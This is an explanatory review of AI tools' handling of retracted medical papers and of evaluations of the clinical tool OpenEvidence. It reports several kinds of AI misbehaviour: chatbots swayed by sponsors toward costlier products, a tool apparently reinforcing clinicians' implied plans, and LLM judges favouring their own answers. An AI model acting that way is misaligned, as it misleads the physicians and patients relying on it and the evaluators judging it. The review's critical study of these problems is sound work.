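*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, run between June and September 2025. The researchers selected the ten most-cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones, most of them medical. For each paper, they asked nine free AI tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why.

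| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools made for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools search fixed collections that their owners update too rarely, while general chatbots can find news of a retraction on the web. They also tested OpenEvidence separately, and it answered all five questions correctly for two of 13 papers.

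The scores combine different abilities. A tool that never found the retracted paper passed the first two questions without recognising a retraction, so Copilot's low number in the last column does not prove that it checks for retractions. But a tool that made one mistake failed the whole paper, and the researchers marked an answer wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" instead of retracted. The test covered only free versions, and the July version of Consensus may not have included its new retraction data.

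*AI misuse of retracted literature*, a study of stem cell research, tested ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek with questions drawn from 93 retracted papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek may have failed to find the retracted papers rather than avoided them, because ChatGPT-4o, which used them most, was also the best at identifying the specific paper behind a question.

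Tools that search the open web or draw on other papers can detect a retraction more easily when it has been publicised. Tay first tried a 2020 paper on scientific mentorship whose retraction had caused a public argument. ScholarQA described both the criticism and the retraction. He then chose a paper that its journal had retracted in 2021, with one Retraction Watch post and no discussion in other articles. This time ScholarQA summarised the findings without a warning, while the deep research tools from OpenAI and Google found the post. Each result comes from a single paper, but together they show why famous retractions make a poor test, since a doctor is more likely to be misled by a retracted trial that nobody has written about.

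Developers can fix this mainly by excluding retracted papers or labelling them. Scopus AI excludes them, and Tay recommends this as the default. Labenbacher and colleagues agree for research tools but think general chatbots should keep the papers and label them, since people may have good reason to ask about them. A doctor who has relied on a trial for years needs to know that the journal has retracted it, and won't learn this from a tool that simply omits the trial.

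A label also lets the tool explain what happened. One of the 15 papers in the test was a large 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 because of errors in how the researchers had assigned some participants to diets, and at the same time published a corrected analysis with similar conclusions. Someone who learned only of the retraction might wrongly conclude that the findings no longer held.

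Removing retracted papers from search results does not remove their influence on other papers. Gracia found that 53% of the retracted papers in his sample were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. An assistant could exclude a retracted trial and still repeat its result from a review that included it.

### A score for handling retractions

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score that would reward AI systems for noticing retractions. The proposal is for "AI scientists", systems that carry out research themselves, but it applies equally well to literature assistants:

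R = 1 − U / max(1, S)

S is the number of citations that support a claim in the answer, and U is the number of those citations that point to retracted papers without a warning. If an answer has 20 supporting citations and presents one retracted trial among them as sound, the score is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. Citing a retracted paper does not lower the score if the answer mentions the retraction. Evaluators could calculate the score from Crossref and Retraction Watch data, though someone would still have to decide which citations support a claim and whether the answer gives a proper warning.

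The score's main weakness is that retracted papers are rare in the literature as a whole. Chauhan estimates that a system that cites broadly from PubMed or Semantic Scholar and ignores retractions completely would often score about 0.998, almost the same as the 1 given to a system that caught every retraction. Chauhan therefore recommends using the score on contested and fraud-prone subjects, where retracted papers are more common. Questions built around known retractions, like those MIT Technology Review used, separate tools much more clearly. On that test, Consensus went from 18 failures in 21 to five.

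The formula also gives every citation equal weight. A retracted trial that provides the only evidence for a treatment lowers the score no more than one cited in passing, and a tool can improve its score by adding sound references that the reader doesn't need. If the tool cites nothing, U is zero and the score is a perfect 1, even if the answer repeats a retracted finding from memory. The formula also penalizes citing a false paper only after someone has withdrawn it. Until April 2026, an answer that described bixonimania as a real disease and cited both preprints would have scored 1.

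## OpenEvidence: what US clinicians ask and what it cites

US physicians have adopted OpenEvidence more widely than any other AI tool for clinical decisions, but it gave fully correct answers about only two of 13 retracted papers, according to Paragi's *OpenEvidence Assessment* (2026). Many physicians started using it without their employers' knowledge. When executives at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, met the company in 2025, they learned that a third of their 9,000 doctors already used it regularly, according to *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a *New York Times* article republished in the Miami Herald.

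Most public information about OpenEvidence's sources, advertising and income comes from the company or market analysts. Independent researchers have mainly tested its references and the quality of its answers.

### Who can use it and where its answers come from

A clinician types a question in plain language, which can include details of a patient's case, and receives a summary with linked references. Deep Consult, a feature the company added in mid-2025, writes a longer report. Martyniuk and McNeil write that verified health professionals and students in the United States and Canada can use the tool free and without limit. People without an account get a restricted version with a weekly cap on questions. The company left the European Union and the United Kingdom in April 2026, but in September it announced a partnership with the AI developer Anthropic to reach physicians in poorer countries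 of Africa and Asia, as Landi (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*.

OpenEvidence's answers may suit American practice better than practice in other countries. Martyniuk and McNeil found that the tool often answers as if the user works in the United States unless the question specifies another location. In *Promise or Precaution* (2026), 11 clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Taiwan and Oman, asked about ten common conditions and gave their hospital and location each time. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but answers to the US-based searches agreed better with treatment guidelines. The raters were the study's authors and made only 80 evaluations, so this is an early indication at most.

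OpenEvidence is a RAG tool, but its developers have published far less about their retrieval than OpenScholar's have. The company's *Why Was This Source Cited?* attributes the choice of sources to a "proprietary evidence retrieval algorithm". Labels in the reference list mark a source as highly relevant, from a top journal such as *The Lancet*, or less than a year old. The labels don't show how much the ranking depends on a journal's name or a paper's age, or which papers narrowly missed the list.

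The reference list can also change from one report to the next. Martyniuk and McNeil asked Deep Consult about cervical screening guidelines for patients aged 18 to 30 on 15 April 2026 and again on 13 May. The first report had 13 references, 12 of them from American sources, and the second had 23, with 19 from American sources. In the matching article from UpToDate, which lists its authors and their interests and costs $579 a year, 50 of the 74 references were from American sources.

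By April 2026, OpenEvidence had content agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), the JAMA Network, the publisher Wiley, Cochrane and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many American cancer specialists follow. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, has confirmed that the company trained its LLM on the full text of *NEJM*. Martyniuk and McNeil could not establish whether the other agreements also allow training on full text.

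### Advertising and patient records

Advertising pays for the free service. Users see ads, many from drug companies, during the roughly five seconds they wait for an answer. The company told the *New York Times* that physicians see ads on 5% of their questions. Investors valued OpenEvidence at $12 billion in January 2026, up from $3.5 billion the previous July.

OpenEvidence's income is less certain. In *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, the market research firm Sacra estimates that it was earning $150 million a year by November 2025, with ads priced at $70 to $150 or more per thousand views. That is hard to reconcile with ads on 5% of questions. Sacra counts 15 million consultations a month, so $150 million a year is about 83 cents per consultation, more than five times the 15 cents that one view brings in at $150 per thousand. If only one consultation in 20 carried an ad, each consultation with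 an ad would have to bring in almost $17. The figures are about seven months apart, and a consultation may include several questions. Even so, the ads probably cost more than Sacra reports, or physicians see them on more than 5% of questions, or the income is lower than Sacra estimates.

*OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 4 December 2026) reported that the company offered to connect its tool to any certified electronic patient-record system in the United States, with no licence or integration fee. Once connected, the tool can show several years of a patient's blood pressure readings beside the relevant guideline. According to the company, more than 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, drew on the patient's record six months after launch. Hospitals can choose a more limited connection. Mount Sinai's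 agreement, for example, put a link to OpenEvidence in the record but gave the company no access to patient data.

Access to patient records could help OpenEvidence check whether a patient resembles those in a trial, which citations alone can't do. But it makes outside audits harder, because researchers usually send every tool the same standard questions, while a doctor at Cedars-Sinai may get an answer that depends on data no auditor can see.

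Nadler said in May 2026 that OpenEvidence was preparing an ad-free version for large hospital groups, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* (2026). Pennic does not say whether the version launched in December has ads.

### What 271 million questions were about

The best evidence on how clinicians use OpenEvidence is a study published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions from 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises the results. The number of monthly active clinicians rose from 355 to 703,265. Relative to their share of the workforce, physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users (a ratio of 2.54, where 1 is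 proportional), followed by doctors still in specialist training (1.84).

The team used an LLM to sort the questions by purpose and topic. Clinical decisions were the subject of 51.9% of them, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions and diagnosis for 13.9%. Depending on the specialty, 35–88% of questions were outside the asker's field.

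Jena concludes from this that physicians often use AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise". That is worrying, because doctors are less likely to notice a missing trial or a poor source in a field they don't know well. But the highest share, in emergency medicine, overstates the problem. Emergency doctors treat heart attacks, strokes and overdoses every day, so a question about a heart attack is within their experience even though its topic is cardiology. It is also sensible for doctors to look things up mainly where they know least, as they have always done with textbooks and colleagues.

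Three of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its content to the company. Jeannot, a Swiss physician who reported both ties on his website, also notes that the study didn't measure the accuracy of the answers or any effect on patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study with federal funding. Only OpenEvidence holds the query records, so a study of this size required its help. The ties matter less for counting questions than they would for judging the quality of the answers.

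The study also casts doubt on the company's best-known statistic, that more than 40% of US physicians, or about 400,000, consult the tool daily. Paragi points out that the company has published no method for it. If the *JAMA* study's 556,200 physicians include everyone who used the tool in those 30 months, about 72% of them would have to use it every day, including weekends. Fierce Healthcare gives a higher count of more than 690,000 verified physicians in July 2026, which would still put the share at about 58%. Daily use by so many physicians seems unlikely, although regular use is clearly very common. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career service for doctors, 45% used the app. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* (2026) gives figures showing that about 65% of US doctors used it by April 2026.

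Jeannot also notes that most published evaluations of such tools use diagnostic cases or exam questions, while physicians ask about treatment more than twice as often as about diagnosis. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 an OpenEvidence model called Darwin became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The score is evidence of wide medical knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the tool finds the trials that should decide between two drugs.

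### Real references, uneven answers

OpenEvidence's references almost always exist. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) sent it 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. If the citations were independent, this result would make a true fabrication rate above about 0.06% unlikely. The default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated about 7% of its references on orthopaedic guidelines.

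A smaller test supports the same conclusion. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), which concerns surgery for a birth defect of the penis, two reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 and five of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly mentioned guidelines without enough detail to look them up. The reviewers counted any article they could not find as fabricated, so a few of those may have been real but obscure.

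Lotan and colleagues deliberately did not test whether the references support the answers. All four of the faulty citations for drug A described earlier could therefore pass their audit, since each of those papers would exist. Their prompts produced an average of 33 citations each, so a doctor who spent one minute on each citation would need more than half an hour per answer. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. How much a few journals dominated varied by specialty.

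There is less evidence on the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review that searched the literature up to January 2026, found 11 peer-reviewed studies, eight that mainly evaluated OpenEvidence and three that used it as a comparison. The tool did best on structured questions that a guideline could settle. Its accuracy varied in complex cases, and it sometimes misinterpreted sources it cited correctly. A preprint on complex subspecialty cases reported accuracy of 41% and 34%. Such questions are designed to be hard, so these figures are a poor guide to the tool's error rate on routine ones, but they concern the cases in which doctors most need help.

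The review also found that OpenEvidence often reinforced clinicians' decisions instead of changing them. This could be good if the decisions were right and the tool supplied evidence for them, but it may also be that the tool tends to support whatever plan the question implies. To find out, researchers would have to give it cases in which the doctor's plan is wrong and count how often its answers contradict the plan.

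All 11 studies are now somewhat out of date. The company updates the tool continuously and introduced three new models in September 2026, months after the review's search ended. Two more recent blinded comparisons of the tool with frontier models reached different conclusions about which gives better answers.

### Grades for the evidence

In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which gives a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer. It builds on GRADE, the framework that Cochrane and the World Health Organization use to judge how far a body of evidence can be trusted. Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that the system first determines whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. The scoring takes into account the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the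 question.

| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | Randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective studies, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable study designs with notable limits, such as small samples or indirect measures of benefit |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limits |
| D | Case reports, laboratory and animal research, or reasoning from how a drug should work |
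| U | No grade possible |

This addresses a weakness of AI summaries, which can present a large trial and a case report in the same confident tone. For example, an answer about the heart drugs of the 1980s that relied on the early studies should get no more than a B, because those studies measured heart rhythm rather than survival. That grade would give a doctor some reason to hesitate before prescribing.

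However, EvidenceGrade assesses only the papers the search retrieved. In the earlier asthma example, missing the three null trials could raise the grade, because the five positive trials agree with one another and the system grades consistent evidence higher. Reviewers using GRADE are supposed to consider whether unfavourable results have gone unpublished, but Nadler's account doesn't include this step.

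A grade of A can also be based on a guideline's strong recommendation, and guideline panels sometimes strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence. An obvious way to test EvidenceGrade is to run it on questions that Cochrane reviewers have already graded and count the disagreements, but Fierce Healthcare gives no such results. Samuel Finlayson, a senior vice president at the company, calls the feature "a starting point" that clinicians will help to improve.

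### Could licences, ads or ranking shape what clinicians see?

All three could plausibly influence clinicians, but so far nobody appears to have shown that they do.

Licences might matter if OpenEvidence can search the full text of some journals but only the abstracts of others. Its answers to clinicians would then omit any side effect reported only in the full text of a trial in an unlicensed journal. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues raise two open questions in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* (2026), written for Open Pharma, a project on the publication of drug-company research. They ask how anyone can be confident that the summaries represent all the evidence when the tool does not have access to every journal, and whether a preference for guidelines, systematic reviews and large trials undervalues studies of ordinary practice.

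Licences could explain the high-impact journals in Lotan and colleagues' audit, but other explanations fit equally well. Those journals publish many of the most important trials, and GPT-4o favored *JAMA* even when it suggested references from memory. The dates of the licensing agreements allow a better test. OpenEvidence announced its deal with *NEJM* in February 2025 and with the JAMA Network in June. If licences affect citations, *NEJM*'s share should have risen relative to *JAMA*'s between those months. The company could check this in its records, and so could researchers who saved enough answers from that period.

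One way advertising could work is by changing the answer. OpenEvidence (2024) rules this out in its advertising policy, describing its advertising and answer systems as "fully unconnected systems" and promising that advertisers will never influence content. Experiments with general chatbots show why that separation is important. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the conflict that arises when an LLM is meant to serve a user but also earns money from a sponsor, for example by recommending a more expensive product that is otherwise no better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments of this kind on 12 LLMs. Adding a short request from the user stopped sponsorship from swaying the recommendations of all 12, but did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products.

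In such experiments, the LLM's instructions include information about the sponsor. If OpenEvidence keeps its systems apart as it promises, its LLM never receives that information and the results don't apply to it. Outsiders can't inspect the separation, but they have no evidence that the company has broken its promise.

The second way requires no breach, because an ad can influence the doctor directly. The policy allows contextual ads, which are normally matched to the subject on the screen, and native ads, which resemble the content around them, though it includes a promise to mark all ads clearly. A doctor who asks how to treat high blood pressure might look at an ad for one drug for five seconds before reading a balanced answer that covers six drugs. EBSCO objects in particular to ads beside material that earns doctors continuing education credit, a practice it says had largely disappeared.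 EBSCO has an interest in the argument because it sells a competing subscription product. A hospital group could test the effect of the ads fairly by giving an ad-free version to randomly chosen departments and comparing what they prescribe with what the other departments prescribe.

The closed ranking has already created a market for advice. The consultancy Precision AQ tells drug companies that their best trial may not appear when physicians search for it. Miller, Gregory and Vaudrey (2026), in *What Physicians See When They Search Your Drug*, recommend choosing journals, abstract structure, keywords and metadata with such platforms in mind, and monitoring the results continually. They insist this is not manipulation, and some of it, such as correcting factual errors, would help everyone. They offer no data showing that it works. If it does, it will favor trials whose sponsors can pay for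 it. A university team whose trial found no benefit is unlikely to hire a consultant to make that result more visible, so the practice could add a new bias to those already in the literature.

Medical librarians would be natural evaluators of OpenEvidence, but many can't access it. US users generally verify that they are health professionals with a National Provider Identifier, a number librarians lack. Without access, the medical librarian Michelle Kraft writes, she can't "assess its sources, search precision, transparency" or help clinicians reach the full text. She is quoted in UBC Wiki, a guide for librarians from the University of British Columbia. The UBC librarian had the same experience and would refer physicians to UpToDate or its competitor DynaMed instead.

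Even with an account, it can be hard to check whether OpenEvidence includes a particular paper. The editorial *OpenEvidence: Enhancing Medical Student Clinical Rotations With AI but With Limitations* noted in January 2025 that users could not search by title, author or journal. Miller and colleagues described a similar difficulty in 2026. Users who suspect that a trial is missing can ask questions that should bring it up, but if it never appears, they can't tell whether it is absent from the collection, ranked too low or missed because of how they worded the question.

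Opinions of OpenEvidence differ in the library world. Philip and Kurian, reviewing it for a medical library journal in January 2026, conclude that librarians can recommend it with confidence. They based this on a comparison with ChatGPT on only a few questions, in which both tools gave similar information and OpenEvidence was faster and more concise. Martyniuk and McNeil were able to use Deep Consult, which is open only to registered users, and by repeating a question about cervical screening they showed how much its reference list can change in four weeks.

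## Two blinded comparisons of OpenEvidence that disagree

Two studies that appeared in June 2026 asked physicians to judge answers from OpenEvidence and from frontier models without knowing which system had written them. Physicians scored the frontier models higher in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature Medicine* study by a team mainly at the New York hospital group NYU Langone. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence in the other study, a preprint that introduced Real-POCQi, a public set of questions. Both studies used real questions from clinicians, so skill at exams cannot explain either result.

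### Exam questions and HealthBench

The NYU team began with 500 questions from each of two public tests. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. HealthBench, from OpenAI, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations in which the system writes the next reply. A judge, usually another LLM, checks the reply against criteria that physicians helped set. The results below come from the study's first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4.1 as the judge. UpToDate Expert AI is UpToDate's AI assistant.

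| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

GPT-5 answered 33 more of the 500 MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence, while the difference between OpenEvidence and Claude could be due to chance. The gap on HealthBench was much wider, but a peer reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had built the test, one OpenAI model had graded the answers and another had scored highest. The reviewer called this an "unavoidable epistemic circularity".

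For the published version, Vishwanath and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge with a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. That made it harder for one company's style to decide the result, but the three judges were also the frontier models being tested. The comparison also became less fair because the team tested these newer models in February 2026 but kept the clinical tools' answers from September to November 2025.

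Both tests are public, so LLMs may have learned the answers in training. In a LinkedIn post that Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence objected that other LLMs recognised common test questions. It also complained that one of its answers had scored 20% lower on HealthBench for lacking a particular email header.

These are reasonable criticisms, but OpenEvidence has relied on similar tests itself. In 2025 it announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam. It later promoted its Darwin model's perfect MedQA score, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. If memorised answers make MedQA useless for comparing frontier models, they also make Darwin's score less impressive.

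### The NYU study's 100 real questions

The NYU team added a blinded evaluation by clinicians at the request of the journal's editor. The team used 100 anonymous questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT. These questions had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three scoring each answer. The comparison also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

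The physicians could add notes to low scores, and the team later sorted 101 of these notes by type of problem. The table includes three of the seven types:

| System | Average score (1–4) | Factual errors noted | Safety-critical omissions noted | Disorganised answers noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
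| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

All 12 physicians ranked the frontier models above the clinical tools, which did no better than Google's free summary. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the questions. In *A bitter lesson for medicine, or a benchmark problem?*, the blogger galsapir (2026) notes that the average scores leave out refusals and that the statistical comparison covers only the 74 questions that all six systems answered.

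Clarity explains part of OpenEvidence's low score. It scored 2.84 for clarity, the lowest of the six. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Raising its clarity rating to that level would close between a third and a half of the gap to the frontier models.

Galsapir points out that the systems differed most on clarity and least on correctness, and concludes that physicians mainly found the "chattier" models easier to read. This conclusion is probably too generous to OpenEvidence. Physicians noted 12 safety-critical omissions in its answers and 10 in those of the three frontier models combined. The notes were optional, so the exact counts mean little, but a missing warning matters even when the rest of the answer is correct.

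The physicians also flagged harmful content and hallucinations, and the systems did not differ significantly on either. This is only weak evidence that they are equally safe. Both problems seem to have been uncommon, so a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 100 questions. An answer that omits a warning may also be unsafe even if nothing in it is harmful.

### The Real-POCQi study

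The Real-POCQi researchers sampled questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. They excluded follow-up questions and requests for translations, documentation or summaries, and had an LLM slightly reword the rest to protect privacy. Physicians then judged answers to 620 of these questions, covering 30 specialties, and to 187 questions from HealthBench.

Each physician saw two answers side by side, in identical formatting, from two of four systems: OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For each of five qualities, the physician judged whether one answer was much better than the other, somewhat better, or about equal. Physicians received only questions from their own specialty. On the OpenEvidence questions, 149 physicians gave 1,156 paired ratings.

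The researchers measured results by the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system wins minus the percentage it loses. If physicians compared OpenEvidence with another system 100 times and preferred OpenEvidence 45 times, preferred the other system 20 times and rated the answers equal 35 times, OpenEvidence's win difference would be 25 percentage points. It would also be 25 points with 62 wins, 37 losses and one tie.

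A win difference of 25 points on accuracy therefore doesn't mean OpenEvidence's answers were 25% more accurate. The losing answers may have contained no errors, because a physician can prefer the more precise of two correct answers.

These are OpenEvidence's win differences, averaged over the three frontier models:

| Quality | Citations hidden (main analysis) | Citations hidden, counting only "much better" or "much worse" | Citations shown |
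|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 9.6 | 35.7 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 19.9 | 46.2 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 19.0 | 59.3 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 17.3 | 51.6 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 11.8 | 59.7 |

OpenEvidence's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 18.4 to 30.8 points. But many of the preferences were mild, as the smaller differences in the middle column show.

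The choice of raters is a more serious concern. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2% completed the evaluation, and fans of the product may have been more willing to reply. However, 71 of the 149 physicians had never had an OpenEvidence account, and they also preferred its answers. Their preference on accuracy was 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 points among users.

### Why the results might differ

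| | NYU study | Real-POCQi study |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100 from a hospital's private GPT | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians, apparently not matched by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Rating method | Each answer scored from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared side by side |
| Frontier models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
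| OpenEvidence version | February 2026, through its website | June 2026, through a software connection (API) |
| Only in this study | Clarity, safety | Source quality, verifiability, clinical utility |

The source of the questions could explain much of the disagreement, because clinicians choose different tools for different tasks. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the physician Adam Rodman, who uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. One of the NYU questions asked for a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain. Clinicians would more naturally give this writing task to a chatbot than to a reference tool, and the Real-POCQi researchers excluded similar requests.

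Each set of questions may therefore favor the kind of tool it came from. OpenEvidence's developers can also use the questions people ask on their platform to improve the product. The company's system had answered the original versions of the Real-POCQi questions in the days before the test, though nothing indicates that this helped it. OpenEvidence also led in accuracy on the HealthBench questions, which came from elsewhere, but by a smaller margin of 14.1 points. The smaller lead is consistent with the idea that the source of the questions matters.

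OpenEvidence may have changed in the roughly four months between the tests, which could explain the reversal. Newer frontier models can't explain it, because updates to GPT and Claude should have improved the frontier models' results, and both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The teams also chose different qualities to rate. Only the NYU physicians rated clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point. They didn't rate citations, while the Real-POCQi physicians rated source quality and verifiability, where a tool built around references should do well. The identical formatting may also have hidden some of the layout problems that the NYU physicians disliked. But both studies rated accuracy and completeness, so the choice of qualities can't explain the whole disagreement.

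Comparing answers side by side makes small differences easier to see. If one system's answers were always slightly better, a physician might give both systems 3 out of 4 but choose the better one in every comparison. The rating method can therefore change how large a lead looks, but it is less likely to change which system leads, unless physicians value different things when they see two answers together.

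Length affected preferences in the Real-POCQi study. All four systems did better on accuracy when their answer was the longer of the two. OpenEvidence led by 35.9 points with the longer answer and 17.2 points with the shorter one, so length explains some of its lead but not all. The NYU team declined a reviewer's suggestion to give all the answers a similar length or format, because length and layout affect how useful an answer is in practice. That choice is sensible for comparing products, but it makes it harder to tell whether physicians were judging the medical content or the presentation.

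The NYU physicians agreed on which systems were better overall, but much less on individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.10–0.20. Their scores were within one point of each other in 89–95% of cases, but that is easy on a four-point scale when most scores are 3 or 4. The Real-POCQi team was similarly lenient, counting two ratings as agreeing if they were at most one step apart. Each question received only 1.9 ratings on average, spread across six possible pairs of systems, so two physicians seldom judged the same pair.

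Matching physicians to questions in their own specialty should make their judgements of accuracy more reliable. But physicians often use OpenEvidence for questions outside their field. A cardiologist may be satisfied with a brief answer about heart failure that leaves a family doctor unsure what to do. The Real-POCQi paper acknowledges that matching may have made the ratings of clinical utility less reliable.

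### Judging sources without seeing them

In the main Real-POCQi analysis, physicians judged which answer had more authoritative sources without seeing the citations. The researchers hid the citations to preserve blinding, because each system's recognisable citation style could have revealed its identity. As a result, the "source quality" comparison did not measure how physicians rated the citations themselves.

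The physicians could still see any sources mentioned in the text of the answers. In one pair of answers about blood tests after weight-loss surgery, both mentioned a professional society's guidelines, and one also mentioned the online textbook Endotext. Physicians could also judge whether an answer sounded like current guidelines in their field. The 38.8-point lead therefore measures how authoritative the answers seemed, not how good their reference lists were.

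When a separate group of 49 physicians saw the citations, OpenEvidence's lead rose to 59.3 points for source quality and 59.7 points for verifiability. These ratings are closer to what "source quality" and "verifiability" normally mean, although some physicians may have recognised OpenEvidence. Its lead in accuracy also grew, from 24.7 to 35.7 points. The citations may have helped physicians confirm that an answer was correct, or only made it more convincing, as may have happened when physicians wrongly trusted CORA.

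Even these physicians probably did not check whether the sources supported the claims. They averaged just under five minutes per comparison, and a few very long sessions probably inflated that average. Checking the dozens of citations that Lotan and colleagues typically received from OpenEvidence would take far longer. An answer with several unsupported citations could therefore have won on both source quality and verifiability.

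Vishwanath and colleagues did not assess citation quality, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Neither study therefore shows whether OpenEvidence's references support its answers better than those of a frontier model with web search.

### LLMs as judges of medical answers

The Real-POCQi study also had the three frontier models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but often ranked the others differently. They were also overconfident and favored their own answers, most of all when judging accuracy.

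This adds to the doubts about the NYU team's HealthBench results, because models from the same companies had graded answers that included their own. But self-preference may not be the main reason OpenEvidence scored poorly on that test. In the Real-POCQi study, LLM judges generally placed OpenEvidence first even though they favored themselves.

At least two other differences could explain why OpenEvidence trailed on HealthBench in the NYU study but led in the Real-POCQi study. HealthBench deducts points for each criterion an answer misses, even a trivial one, whereas a physician comparing two answers can ignore a missing email header. OpenEvidence also received about nine months of updates between the two tests. Researchers could separate these explanations by having physicians and LLMs grade both the old and the new answers, once with the HealthBench criteria and once side by side.

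### Accusations and replies

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence wrote to the editors of *Nature Medicine* to demand a retraction and a public apology. On X, the company accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who helped supervise the study, replied that his team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the institution and the journal required, but declined to comment further.

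If the accusation is true, readers should have known about the request. But the physicians did not know which system had written each answer, so the accusation would not show that their scores were wrong. A conflict of interest could still have influenced the choice of questions or scoring criteria. Outsiders can't fully check this, because the team published its scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set. UpToDate also complained that the sample was not reproducible and that the study had no rigorous standard for a correct answer.

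OpenEvidence was more involved in the study that favored it. The company helped plan the data collection, recruited the physicians, ran the survey and paid the participants. The researchers were not affiliated with the company. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, and the statistician analyzed the ratings without knowing which system was which. The team released all the questions, answers and ratings.

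These safeguards make it unlikely that OpenEvidence influenced the analysis, but they protect the earlier steps less well. Readers still have to trust that the company sampled the questions and ran the survey as agreed. An independent organisation could repeat the data collection using the same public questions.

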